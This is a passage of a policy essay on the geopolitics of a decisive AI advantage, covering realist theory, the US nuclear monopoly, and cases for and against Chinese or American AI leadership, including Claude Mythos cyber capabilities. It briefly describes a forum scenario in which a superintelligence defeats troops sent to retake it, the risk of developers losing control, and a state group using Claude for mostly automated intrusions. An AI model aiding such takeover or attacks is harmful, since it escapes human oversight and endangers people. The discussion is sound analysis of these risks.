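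In *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, Slenzok criticizes Mearsheimer's assumptions about uncertainty, survival and rationality, and argues that states do not treat national survival as an absolute goal. This weakens the claim that great powers must always seek more power. It weakens the argument about decisive advantages less, because that argument requires only that the holder's intentions might be bad, or become bad, while the advantage lasts.

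Stephen Walt of Harvard gives intentions a larger role. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), he argues that states join forces against the most threatening country, which may not be the most powerful. A country's threat depends on its total power, how near it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive it seems. This helps explain why Western European countries allied with the United States after 1945, even though it was the strongest country. The Soviet Union was closer, had a huge army in Europe, and seemed more aggressive. Mearsheimer can explain some of this too, because an ocean separated the United States from Europe.

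The two theories disagree most about whether an AI advantage should worry the leader's friends. Mearsheimer's reasoning gives Japan reason to worry about American superiority. Under Walt's theory, Japan might reasonably welcome it and worry about China, which is nearer and which many Japanese people see as hostile. But distance would offer less protection against cyberattacks and long-range autonomous weapons, and the leader's total power and ability to attack would both be enormous. Japan's safety would then depend almost entirely on American intentions, and no other country would be strong enough to protect it if those changed.

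### Promises that nobody can enforce

The leading state may struggle to reassure others by promising restraint. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon argued that because war is costly, two states should usually be able to find a peaceful bargain that both prefer. One reason they may fail is a commitment problem. The bargain may later stop suiting the stronger state, and no court or police force can make that state keep its word.

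Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 units to each, and each would lose 10 units by fighting a war, whether or not it won. If they are equally strong, each has a 50% chance of winning, so war is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to either side. An equal split gives each 50, so both keep the peace.

Now suppose that one country's AI raises its chance of winning to 95%. War is worth 95 − 10 = 85 to that country and 5 − 10 = −5 to the other. The weaker country would do better to hand over the whole territory than to fight for it. The stronger one could therefore gain another 50 units just by making a demand. Its old promise to accept an equal split is credible only if it would lose more than 50 units by breaking it, whether through lost trade, lost allies, trouble at home or a bad conscience. The weaker country can foresee this before the balance shifts, so it may be tempted to fight early.

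The leader may still be able to make a credible promise, because breaking it could do the leader serious harm. A government might keep its word because its voters demand it or because it expects to need partners later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions that AGI might also help by letting countries make binding commitments. For example, two governments might inspect an AI system together and then give it control of something valuable that either would lose by breaking its promise. This could work while both sides are strong enough to protect the arrangement, but once one side has a decisive advantage, it may be able to replace the AI or seize whatever the AI controls.

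### Whether a dominant state can bind itself

The best-developed case against the claim about promises comes from the political scientist John Ikenberry, who thinks powerful states can make their restraint believable. In *After Victory* (2001), he studies how the winners of major wars treated weaker countries. He argues that a winner that uses all of its power gets its way for a while but has to keep forcing others to obey. It can do better by joining institutions that limit its power and give weaker states a say, because those states then have reasons to cooperate even after its power declines. The United States did this after 1945 through NATO and the international economic institutions. Its allies could also lobby Congress and follow American debates in the press, so they had some warning of policy changes.

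William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that a world with one dominant power can be peaceful. In his view, the American lead after the Cold War was too large for any other state to challenge, so other great powers had less reason to compete for first place and the United States had less reason to fear them.

Nuno Monteiro, a political scientist at Yale, replied in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that Wohlforth had looked mainly at great powers. The United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended, mostly against much weaker countries such as Iraq, Serbia and Afghanistan. Monteiro attributed this partly to there being only one great power. A small state that distrusts the great power has no rival superpower to protect it, so it may try to build nuclear weapons, and the great power may attack to stop it. This can happen even when the great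 power wants only to preserve the existing order, because the small state can't be sure of that.

Monteiro shows that small countries can still face war while the great powers are at peace with one another. He does not show that one dominant power causes more wars overall, since the Cold War had terrible wars too and American leaders could have chosen differently over Iraq. In his later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), he adds that nuclear weapons let the other major powers feel safe without matching American strength. A decisive military advantage would take that safety away, so the calm that Wohlforth describes may not carry over to a world in which one country has such an advantage.

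Ikenberry's examples have a similar limitation. After 1945 the United States wanted bases, trade and allies against the Soviet Union, so partners could punish it by withdrawing cooperation. A state with obedient AI workers and weapons would need partners much less. NATO outlasted the Soviet Union, which suggests that institutions can survive after the original need for them is gone. But the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without Security Council approval and over the objections of France and Germany, so these institutions could not stop a determined American president.

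Weaker countries' consent can also be misleading evidence that a powerful state is restrained. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, which applies republican theory to hegemons, warns that calling a powerful state "benevolent" because others consent to its leadership may downplay its coercive features. A weaker country may agree because it likes the terms or because refusing would be hopeless, and the agreement may look the same in both cases.

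### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. This is the closest historical parallel to a decisive AI advantage, and the United States didn't use its bombs to conquer anyone. If American values or institutions explain that restraint, a well-meaning country with a decisive AI advantage may pose little danger. The case is much less reassuring if the United States held back because it had too few bombs.

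Several prominent people wanted the United States to exploit its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, argued in 1948 that the West should press its demands on the Soviet Union before the Soviets had the bomb.

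The philosopher Bertrand Russell mainly wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He hoped the threat would be enough, but was willing to accept a war if it wasn't. Hendrycks and colleagues describe him as "ordinarily a staunch pacifist" who proposed preventive nuclear strikes, meaning strikes made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. His position was more conditional than their description suggests, and he had supported the war against Hitler. He had no wish to conquer Russia, but Russians would still have found his position terrifying.

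The Truman administration tried diplomacy, and in June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented its plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear facilities everywhere and inspect the rest, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before any controls began.

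This was an almost pure commitment problem. The American plan required the Soviets to open their country to inspectors and trust the Americans to disarm later, while the Soviet plan required the Americans to disarm first and trust the Soviets to admit inspectors later. The talks might have failed even without this problem, since Stalin was already building a bomb and historians disagree about how much Washington wanted a deal. Some researchers now propose a similar international monopoly on advanced AI research, and Rendall and colleagues expect it to face some of the same obstacles.

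The United States used its monopoly cautiously. It did not attack the Soviet Union or use the bomb to force Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe. When the Soviets blockaded West Berlin in 1948, it supplied the city by air and sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a veiled threat, although those aircraft were not equipped to drop atomic bombs.

The United States treated Britain less well. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full nuclear cooperation after the war. Roosevelt died the next year, and in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of the cooperation. Most members of Congress didn't know about the agreement. Britain, a close ally that had relied on Roosevelt's promise, decided to build its own bomb.

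The United States had few atomic bombs in the late 1940s, which explains much of its caution towards the Soviet Union. It had 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Crews needed days to assemble a bomb, and for much of the period only about thirty aircraft could carry one. In 1949 a military committee led by Air Force general Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Soviet troops might meanwhile have overrun Western Europe. The American nuclear monopoly was therefore a partial advantage, and the United States could not have dictated terms without a very destructive war.

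Small numbers can't be the whole explanation. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had far fewer and little ability to deliver them to American cities. The Eisenhower administration still rejected preventive war in 1954. Eisenhower had a practical reason to hold back, because Soviet forces could have devastated America's European allies, but moral reluctance also mattered. Truman told his advisers in 1948 that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women and children.

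The United States made a similar decision about China. Hendrycks and colleagues note that it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. China had no bomb until October 1964 and could not have retaliated against American cities. The United States decided against an attack, so China was not harmed. But China's safety had depended on a discussion among American officials in which no Chinese person had a say, and Pettit objects to this kind of dependence.

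The nuclear monopoly did not make the United States safe for long either. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) says the monopoly brought the country unparalleled international influence, but the arms race that followed took it closer to destruction than ever before. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of disaster at between one in three and one in two.

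The American nuclear monopoly after the Second World War is good evidence that a government can show restraint towards a weaker enemy, and anyone who thinks abuse is certain has to explain that restraint. But the monopoly lasted only four years, under one president, with an arsenal that could not have won a quick victory. A decisive AI advantage might last for decades, and its holder might have far less to lose by using it.

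### Republican checks on superintelligence

The political scientist Daniel Deudney has long argued that people are insecure both when nobody governs them and when one power governs without limits. His remedy is a system in which several centres of power restrain each other, as the branches of government do under the American constitution. In *Bounding Superpowers* (2024), he and Devanshu Singh apply this republican idea to superintelligence, which they write "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God" (quoted in Rendall et al.).

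If power over such a system were divided, no president, general or company could direct it alone. One body might control the chips, another the model's weights and a third its military use, with each able to stop the others. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, a forum post, imagines that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the training programme decides to seize power. If the president sends soldiers to take the data centres, the AI defeats them. Checks that existed only on paper would be useless by then, so governments would have to build them into the chips, the software and the chain of command beforehand.

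Even very good checks of this kind would mainly protect the leading country's own citizens. Eighteenth-century Britain had a parliament that limited its king, but the American colonists elected none of its members, so this limit did not protect them from Parliament itself. Foreigners would be safer if they held some of the checks themselves. Inspectors from several countries could monitor the most powerful systems, or governments could place essential chips abroad, where other countries could switch them off. Rival states could also keep the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If any of these checks worked, the leading state would no longer have a decisive advantage, because another country could stop it.

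## The case against a Chinese advantage

Any government with a decisive advantage would have other countries at its mercy. The case against a Chinese advantage adds that China's government would probably use that power against them. Anthropic gives the fullest version of this argument in *2028*, published in May 2026. Its chief executive gave a shorter version that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which urged AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up.

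Under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree to limit the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" that American companies hold over authoritarian governments (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). He thinks Chinese projects would pull ahead if the American companies slowed by more than that.

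He agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". One reason is that Chinese developers might lose control of their AI. The other is that, if they kept control, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

### The argument in steps

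Together, Anthropic and Amodei make an argument with four premises:

1. The country that leads in AI will shape the rules for how everyone uses it.
2. The Chinese Communist Party would use a lead to gain military advantage over democracies.
3. Armed forces can put new AI capabilities to use quickly, so even a short lead is dangerous.
4. China will catch up or pull ahead unless democracies act to stay in front.

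People who make this case conclude that democracies need a lead in AI. Anthropic thinks democracies could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if the US government tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones.

That figure is an estimate of what is achievable. The four premises do not show that six months would be too short or that two years would be enough.

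Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028 also falls well short of a decisive Chinese advantage. In it, Chinese models are still a few months behind, and China gains ground by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply. Someone who only wants to stop China from dominating the world could accept parity, since a country can't dominate an equal rival. Anthropic replies that a close race would push companies and governments to neglect safety.

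Bill Drexel also rejects parity. In *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, he argues that the United States needs "decisive technical superiority". He expects China to refuse to cooperate seriously on autonomous weapons, state surveillance, genetic engineering and catastrophic accidents. He thinks near-equality with such a rival would lower standards in all four areas.

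American politicians often make the case in moral terms. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* that Senator Jim Banks called AI "a moral race" that the United States must not lose to its "biggest adversary".

The two governments have cooperated a little since Drexel wrote. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed the hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but he still wants to keep the export controls and insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

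### Whether the leader writes the rules

A leading country could shape the rules through its products. Developers decide what their models will refuse to do and how the models answer political questions, and those decisions also affect users abroad. Chinese regulations of July 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a school in Kenya that adopted a Chinese chatbot might get the Chinese Communist Party's account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

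But users can change an open-weight model. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original avoided, and published the result. The premise is more convincing for closed models, which their developers still control after release.

Leading in a technology gives a country limited influence over how other governments use it. Americans invented the internet, but China built a heavily censored version of its own. Drexel's report rates American and Chinese influence over the norms of AI warfare as only medium, because less advanced countries can easily adapt AI tools for the battlefield. If he is right, neither China nor the United States could set the rules of war just by leading in AI.

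### What China's armed forces want from AI

Chinese leaders have been open about wanting AI for war. In his report to the Party Congress in October 2017, Xi called for faster development of "intelligent" military capabilities. China's 2019 defence white paper stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Chinese doctrine describes a progression from mechanised forces, with tanks and aircraft, to "informatised" forces, which depend on networks and precision weapons. The next stage is "intelligentised" forces, in which AI helps commanders make decisions and directs unmanned vehicles.

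According to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, the Pentagon concluded in its December 2025 report to Congress that China expects the next revolution in warfare to come when armies fully integrate AI into their joint forces.

Language models also have more mundane military uses. The Pentagon lists writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and tailoring propaganda, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). The Pentagon's previous report noted that Chinese military researchers had complained that too few staff knew foreign languages and cultures well enough to write authentic content, a problem generative AI could solve.

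The army gets much of this technology from civilians. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the government makes companies and universities support military research. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI, and Reuters later found about a dozen army tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek models. Tenders are requests to buy, so they don't prove Anthropic's claim that the army has already deployed the models.

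All this is good evidence that China would turn an AI lead into military power, but not that its intent is hostile, because most large armies are doing the same. The same month that Pentagon report came out, the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff commercial AI models.

The premise about speed also applies to both countries. A leader's advantage in the field equals its lead in models, plus the time its rival needs to deploy a new model, minus the time it needs itself. Suppose American models are six months ahead, the US military takes twelve months to deploy one, and China's takes three. The American advantage would be 6 + 3 − 12 = −3 months, so China would field the capability three months before the United States. If both militaries took two weeks, the American lead would still be six months. Fast deployment is therefore a danger to democracies mainly if China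 deploys faster than they do, and in that case faster procurement might help democracies as much as a longer lead in models.

### How China treats other countries now

The evidence that China would use an AI advantage hostilely comes mostly from its conduct. In February 2024 American security agencies reported that a Chinese state hacking group, Volt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations, and in some cases had kept its access for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, because the targets made little sense for ordinary spying. China denies involvement.

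AI has already made this kind of hacking easier. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders largely have to take its word for this. The attackers used an American model, which shows that a country can benefit from frontier AI without leading in it. But leading would help, because the leader's government could use a new model to find flaws and exploit them before anyone else had fixed them. Anthropic makes this point about its own Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help.

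Taiwan faces the most serious threat. It governs itself, but China claims it, and a Chinese law of 2005 authorises "non-peaceful means" if the prospects for peaceful unification run out. The Pentagon found that in 2024 China "tested essential components" of its options for an invasion, including strikes on American forces in the Pacific (Breaking Defense, 2025). China began another exercise around the island, "Justice Mission 2025", on 29 December 2025 (Erickson, *The Pentagon’s New China Report*, 2025).

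China also tries to sway public opinion in Taiwan. DefenseScoop quotes Pentagon findings that, during China's military exercises in May and October 2024, accounts posing as Taiwanese citizens exaggerated China's military strength and spread false stories that the United States and Japan would not help Taiwan. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Pentagon sees the drills and the information campaign as one effort to make Taiwan's government capitulate. If the Pentagon is right, better AI could help Beijing take the island without a landing, by making resistance seem pointless.

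China claims most of the South China Sea and rejects a 2016 ruling by an international tribunal that its claim to historic rights there had no legal basis. In June 2024, Chinese coast guards with knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats near Second Thomas Shoal, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. China is still building in these waters. Ha (2026) reports in *China & Taiwan Update, August 21, 2026* that satellite images suggest China has finished an artificial island at Antelope Reef.

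Trade gives Beijing another kind of leverage. Tarun Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that China wants to buy America's best technology while its officials ration licences for rare earths and magnets. Chhabra shares Anthropic's interest in chip controls, but China did begin requiring licences in April 2025 for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, and some foreign car factories had to stop production. In October it announced much wider rules, then suspended them for a year in November, after Xi met President Trump.

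China issued the first set of rules after the United States sharply raised tariffs, and the second after it extended export controls to more Chinese companies. The rules show that China will exploit other countries' dependence when it is in a dispute, so a country that relied on Chinese AI to run its hospitals or power grid would have reason to worry about future disputes.

China's conduct therefore supports the second premise quite well on Taiwan, the Philippines and cyberspace. It gives much less reason to think that China would attack countries it has no quarrel with.

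### A lead in what?

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States needs strong AI but thinks Amodei's claim about a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what the lead would be in, since one country could have the best model while the other had better robots, more factories or faster adoption. He adds, as Fearon does, that better models are no substitute for factories. In his view, what would matter is a specific gap, such as Chinese cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor recover from.

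Drones can't reach the submarines that carry American, British and French missiles, which is a serious problem for Amodei's example. China could much more plausibly "militarily dominate democracies" that don't have nuclear weapons, such as Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines.

But Bauschard's emphasis on factories also makes China look more dangerous. Chhabra cites estimates that China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's and that its shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times as large. In December 2026 a Washington consultancy found that China now spends more on military equipment than the United States, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. If both countries had equally good models, China could probably build far more drones and ships. That is a reason for Americans to want better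 AI, but it also suggests a lead of a year or two in models might not be enough without more factories.

Others doubt that China is about to take the lead. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who think China would win if the United States slowed down misread Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead. The American lead in compute supports Vagle's comparison, but satellites can't show how good an unreleased AI model is in the way they could show how many missiles a country had.

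### What Beijing wants

Chhabra told the senators that the Chinese Communist Party seeks "run-the-table dominance" of the most important technologies and supply chains. As evidence, he described "dual circulation", a strategy that he said would free China from foreign suppliers while making other countries depend on Chinese goods. He also quoted Xi, who told the Politburo in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" in core technologies and "firmly seize the initiative" in AI. This is good evidence that China wants to lead in technology and be hard to sanction, but it doesn't show that China wants to rule the world.

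Mateusz looked for such evidence in early 2025 and did not find it. The Party had not stated a clear view on whether to pursue AI that would give it a decisive advantage, and it seemed mostly interested in particular applications. He cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who pointed out that the congressional commission offered no evidence that China was pursuing AGI for this purpose when it called for an AI "Manhattan Project".

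Later developments fit that picture only partly. In August 2025 the Chinese government published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. A month later, however, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Alibaba is a private company, but the Party has great power over it and could take over a successful project. A large secret state project is also possible, but it would probably leave some trace, because it would need a great many chips and Chinese laboratories already complain of having too few.

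Scholars disagree about China's wider aims as well. Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, argued in *The Long Game* (2021) that Beijing has a long-term strategy to displace the American-led order, first in Asia and then globally. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan argued nearly the opposite in a 2025 article in *International Security*. They see China as a status quo power whose leaders care most about stability at home and whose claims abroad are limited and long-standing. Those claims include Taiwan, so a terrible war is possible even if their more reassuring view is right.

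The Chinese government describes its policy as defensive and promised in a 2019 white paper never to seek hegemony, expansion or spheres of influence. A People's Daily editor calls China "clearly a defensive power" in Global Times' *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative* (2025) and argues that national policy, not technology, decides whether countries go to war. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States has fought several.

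Whether a policy is defensive depends on which territory a government thinks it is defending. Beijing considers Taiwan part of China, so it could attack the island and describe the attack as self-defence. It could say the same of an attack on the reefs it disputes with the Philippines and Vietnam. People in Taiwan, the Philippines and Vietnam can therefore believe that China is sincere in calling its policy defensive and still feel threatened.

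### Aims that grow with power

People who fear a Chinese advantage can accept that Beijing's aims are limited today and still argue that they may grow as China becomes more powerful. The preface to the Pentagon report, which appears in Small Wars Journal's *Report to Congress on Military and Security Developments* (2025), describes China's military focus as "currently" the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan to the Malay Peninsula. Twenty years ago China could not have challenged American forces even there.

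China's defence white papers of 1998 and 2000, for example, stated that it had no military bases in any foreign country. It opened one in Djibouti in 2017, after its trade and navy had grown. *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2025) lists a second facility, at Ream in Cambodia, as operational. Similarly, Xi said at the White House in September 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, but by 2018 it had put missiles on three of them.

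China has two foreign facilities, which is very few for a great power. Its ambitions are growing, but so did American ambitions as the United States became richer in the late nineteenth century. It would therefore be unwise to treat China's current aims as permanent, though the American example doesn't show how far they would grow.

There is also evidence that a stronger China might be more patient. The political scientist Taylor Fravel found in *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008) that China had compromised in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, and that it tended to use force when its bargaining position was weakening. On that evidence, a China that expected to get Taiwan eventually might wait. But a decisive advantage would weaken its reason to wait, because waiting makes most sense when an attack would bring heavy losses.

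### Who would have most to fear

Even a partial Chinese advantage could be disastrous for Taiwan. China could cut the island's communications, blockade its ports and use better targeting to keep American ships away. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026*, judges that China is probably improving its ability to mobilise civilian resources for military purposes, which would help with a long blockade. Taiwan is preparing too, and in August 2026 its parliament approved about $7.3 billion for unmanned systems over six years, according to Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026*. China's military leadership also has problems, since Xi has removed many generals.

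A large American lead could endanger Taiwan as well. In a March 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Fravel's findings make that warning more credible. A war there could also cripple American AI development, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

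America's allies in Asia would face pressure short of war. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Beijing responded by advising its citizens not to travel to Japan and halting imports of Japanese seafood. With a large AI advantage, China could threaten power stations and ports instead, and Japan would be less sure that the United States would take risks to protect it. Japan and South Korea might then give way to China on issues such as American bases, or build nuclear weapons. European allies are farther away and have fewer disputes with China, so they would have more to fear from hacking and trade pressure than from attack.

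A Chinese advantage would affect non-aligned countries differently. India has a disputed border with China, and Vietnam disputes islands with it, so both share some of Taiwan's reasons for concern. Brazil and Kenya have no such disputes and might welcome cheap Chinese AI. In Anthropic's bad scenario, data centres built by Huawei and Alibaba spread through poorer countries and give Beijing "significant influence" over those markets. But these countries also fear exclusion, and Drexel's report notes that some developing countries suspect rich ones of using safety rules to hold them back, and that China has encouraged this suspicion.

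A Kenyan ministry that had downloaded an open-weight Chinese model could keep running it after a dispute with Beijing, though it might lose access to new chips, repairs and better models. It could also turn to an American supplier, but China could prevent that if it had a decisive advantage.

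## The case against an American advantage

A country that replaced a Chinese AI supplier with an American one would depend on Washington instead of Beijing. Whether that is safer depends on how the United States treats countries that can't resist it. The case against an American advantage has four premises:

1. The United States already uses force and economic pressure against countries that cannot match it.
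2. AI would make both cheaper to use.
3. If the advantage were decisive, those countries would have no other power to turn to.
4. American elections do not protect people abroad, who cannot vote in them.

On this view, people in other countries would face more coercion from the United States and could do less about it. The argument does not depend on American leaders being malicious, or worse than Chinese ones.

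### Force against weaker countries

On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed sites in and around Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. President Trump said the United States would "run" Venezuela for a time. Eight weeks later the United States and Israel began a much larger bombing campaign against Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. The UN Security Council had authorised neither attack.

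AI contributed to both operations, mainly by speeding up intelligence work. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Anthropic's Claude in the Maduro raid, through software made by Palantir, but gave few details. In Iran, according to The Washington Post, a Palantir system that included Claude suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance, and American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, said that AI tools let his staff sift huge amounts of data in seconds, and that humans made the final decisions about what to shoot. Both operations still depended mainly on aircraft, missiles and human spies, and the United States could probably have carried them out without language models.

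Speed can make mistakes more likely. On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, and Iranian officials said more than 160 people died, most of them children. The New York Times reported that a preliminary American inquiry attributed the strike to outdated target data. AI may have had no part in that mistake, but officers who must review a thousand targets in a day have less time to notice that a building is now a school.

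The war also showed that even a large partial advantage falls far short of a decisive one. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states, killed American soldiers, and nearly stopped oil tankers from passing through the Strait of Hormuz. The Islamic Republic was still in power when the two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April.

Defenders of these operations can point out that both governments were brutal. Maduro had almost certainly lost the 2024 election, and Iranian forces had killed thousands of protesters in January. Both countries also had long quarrels with Washington, so the attacks are weak evidence that the United States would attack a country it had no quarrel with. China's conduct towards Taiwan and the Philippines is likewise weak evidence of how it would treat countries it has no quarrel with.

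If AI reduced the losses from military operations, the United States could attack more often even if its leaders became no more aggressive. Suppose a government has ten disputes with weaker countries, and winning them would be worth 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 units. If a military operation leads to losses of 75 units, including casualties and damage to the government's reputation, force is worthwhile in three of the disputes. If AI cuts those losses to 35 units, force is worthwhile in seven. Many of these countries would probably give in before any fighting began, so there might be fewer wars, but they would still lose what they conceded.

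### Sanctions, tariffs and chips

American economic pressure works because other countries can't easily replace what the United States controls, especially the dollar. A foreign bank that the US Treasury cuts off from dollar payments loses much of its business, so foreign companies often obey American sanctions that their own governments oppose. In 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions. The European Union told its companies not to comply, but the French oil company Total and many others left Iran anyway.

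Brazil resisted more successfully. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods and demanded an end to the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro, the former president. The Treasury imposed sanctions on the judge in charge of the case. Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro in September, and by the end of the year the United States had exempted coffee and beef from the tariff and lifted the sanctions. Brazil could hold out partly because it sells far more to China than to the United States. If the United States had a decisive advantage, it could make China stop buying Brazilian goods.

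Chip controls put similar pressure on AI development. Washington claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and it persuaded the Dutch government to keep ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, including Poland, Switzerland and India. That May, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule. Its stated reason, quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), was that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Poland and India benefited only because their interests happened to match those of American companies.

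Many foreigners support some of this pressure, such as the sanctions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine. AI would make all of it easier to apply. Investigators now spend months tracing the shell companies and ship movements that hide sanctioned trade, and AI could do much of that work in hours. Withholding access to AI could also become a form of pressure, as it briefly did in June 2026.

### Claude Mythos, an ability that one country had

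When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of a machine. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound impressive, but the developers of OpenBSD and Linux have since repaired these flaws, so they were real.

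Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. All 11 partners are headquartered in the United States. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations to the programme.

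Chinese officials feared that the United States could use Mythos as a weapon and resented that Anthropic denied China access even for ordinary purposes, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. In September Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in an official journal. He wrote that some countries could now find flaws in bulk and link them into attacks automatically, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China or discuss China's own hacking.

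The fear was reasonable even without such evidence. The United States has used cyber weapons before, most famously the Stuxnet worm in Iran. Anthropic had also written that abilities like Mythos's were another reason why America and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". A Chinese official who read that would not believe the programme was purely defensive.

But the programme made Chinese computers safer too. When Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw, its customers in China get the repair, and China's own operating systems are often based on Linux, so they can use its repairs as well. Software used only by Chinese organisations did not benefit, and an American agency with access to the model could have searched it for flaws to exploit, though nobody has shown publicly that one did.

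The advantage was also temporary. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which suggests that China could soon have something similar. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai predicted in June that China would have a comparable model before the end of the year. It also cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering whether to keep foreigners from using China's most advanced models, the kind of restriction that Chinese officials complain about.

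### Whether Anthropic was right to withhold it

The best defence of the restrictions is that a public release would have given criminals the same ability. Simon Willison, a developer who does not work for Anthropic, made this case on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), and accepted the company's argument that the software industry needed time to prepare. Hospitals in Kenya and Brazil run much of the same software as American ones, and attackers could have used thousands of unrepaired flaws against them.

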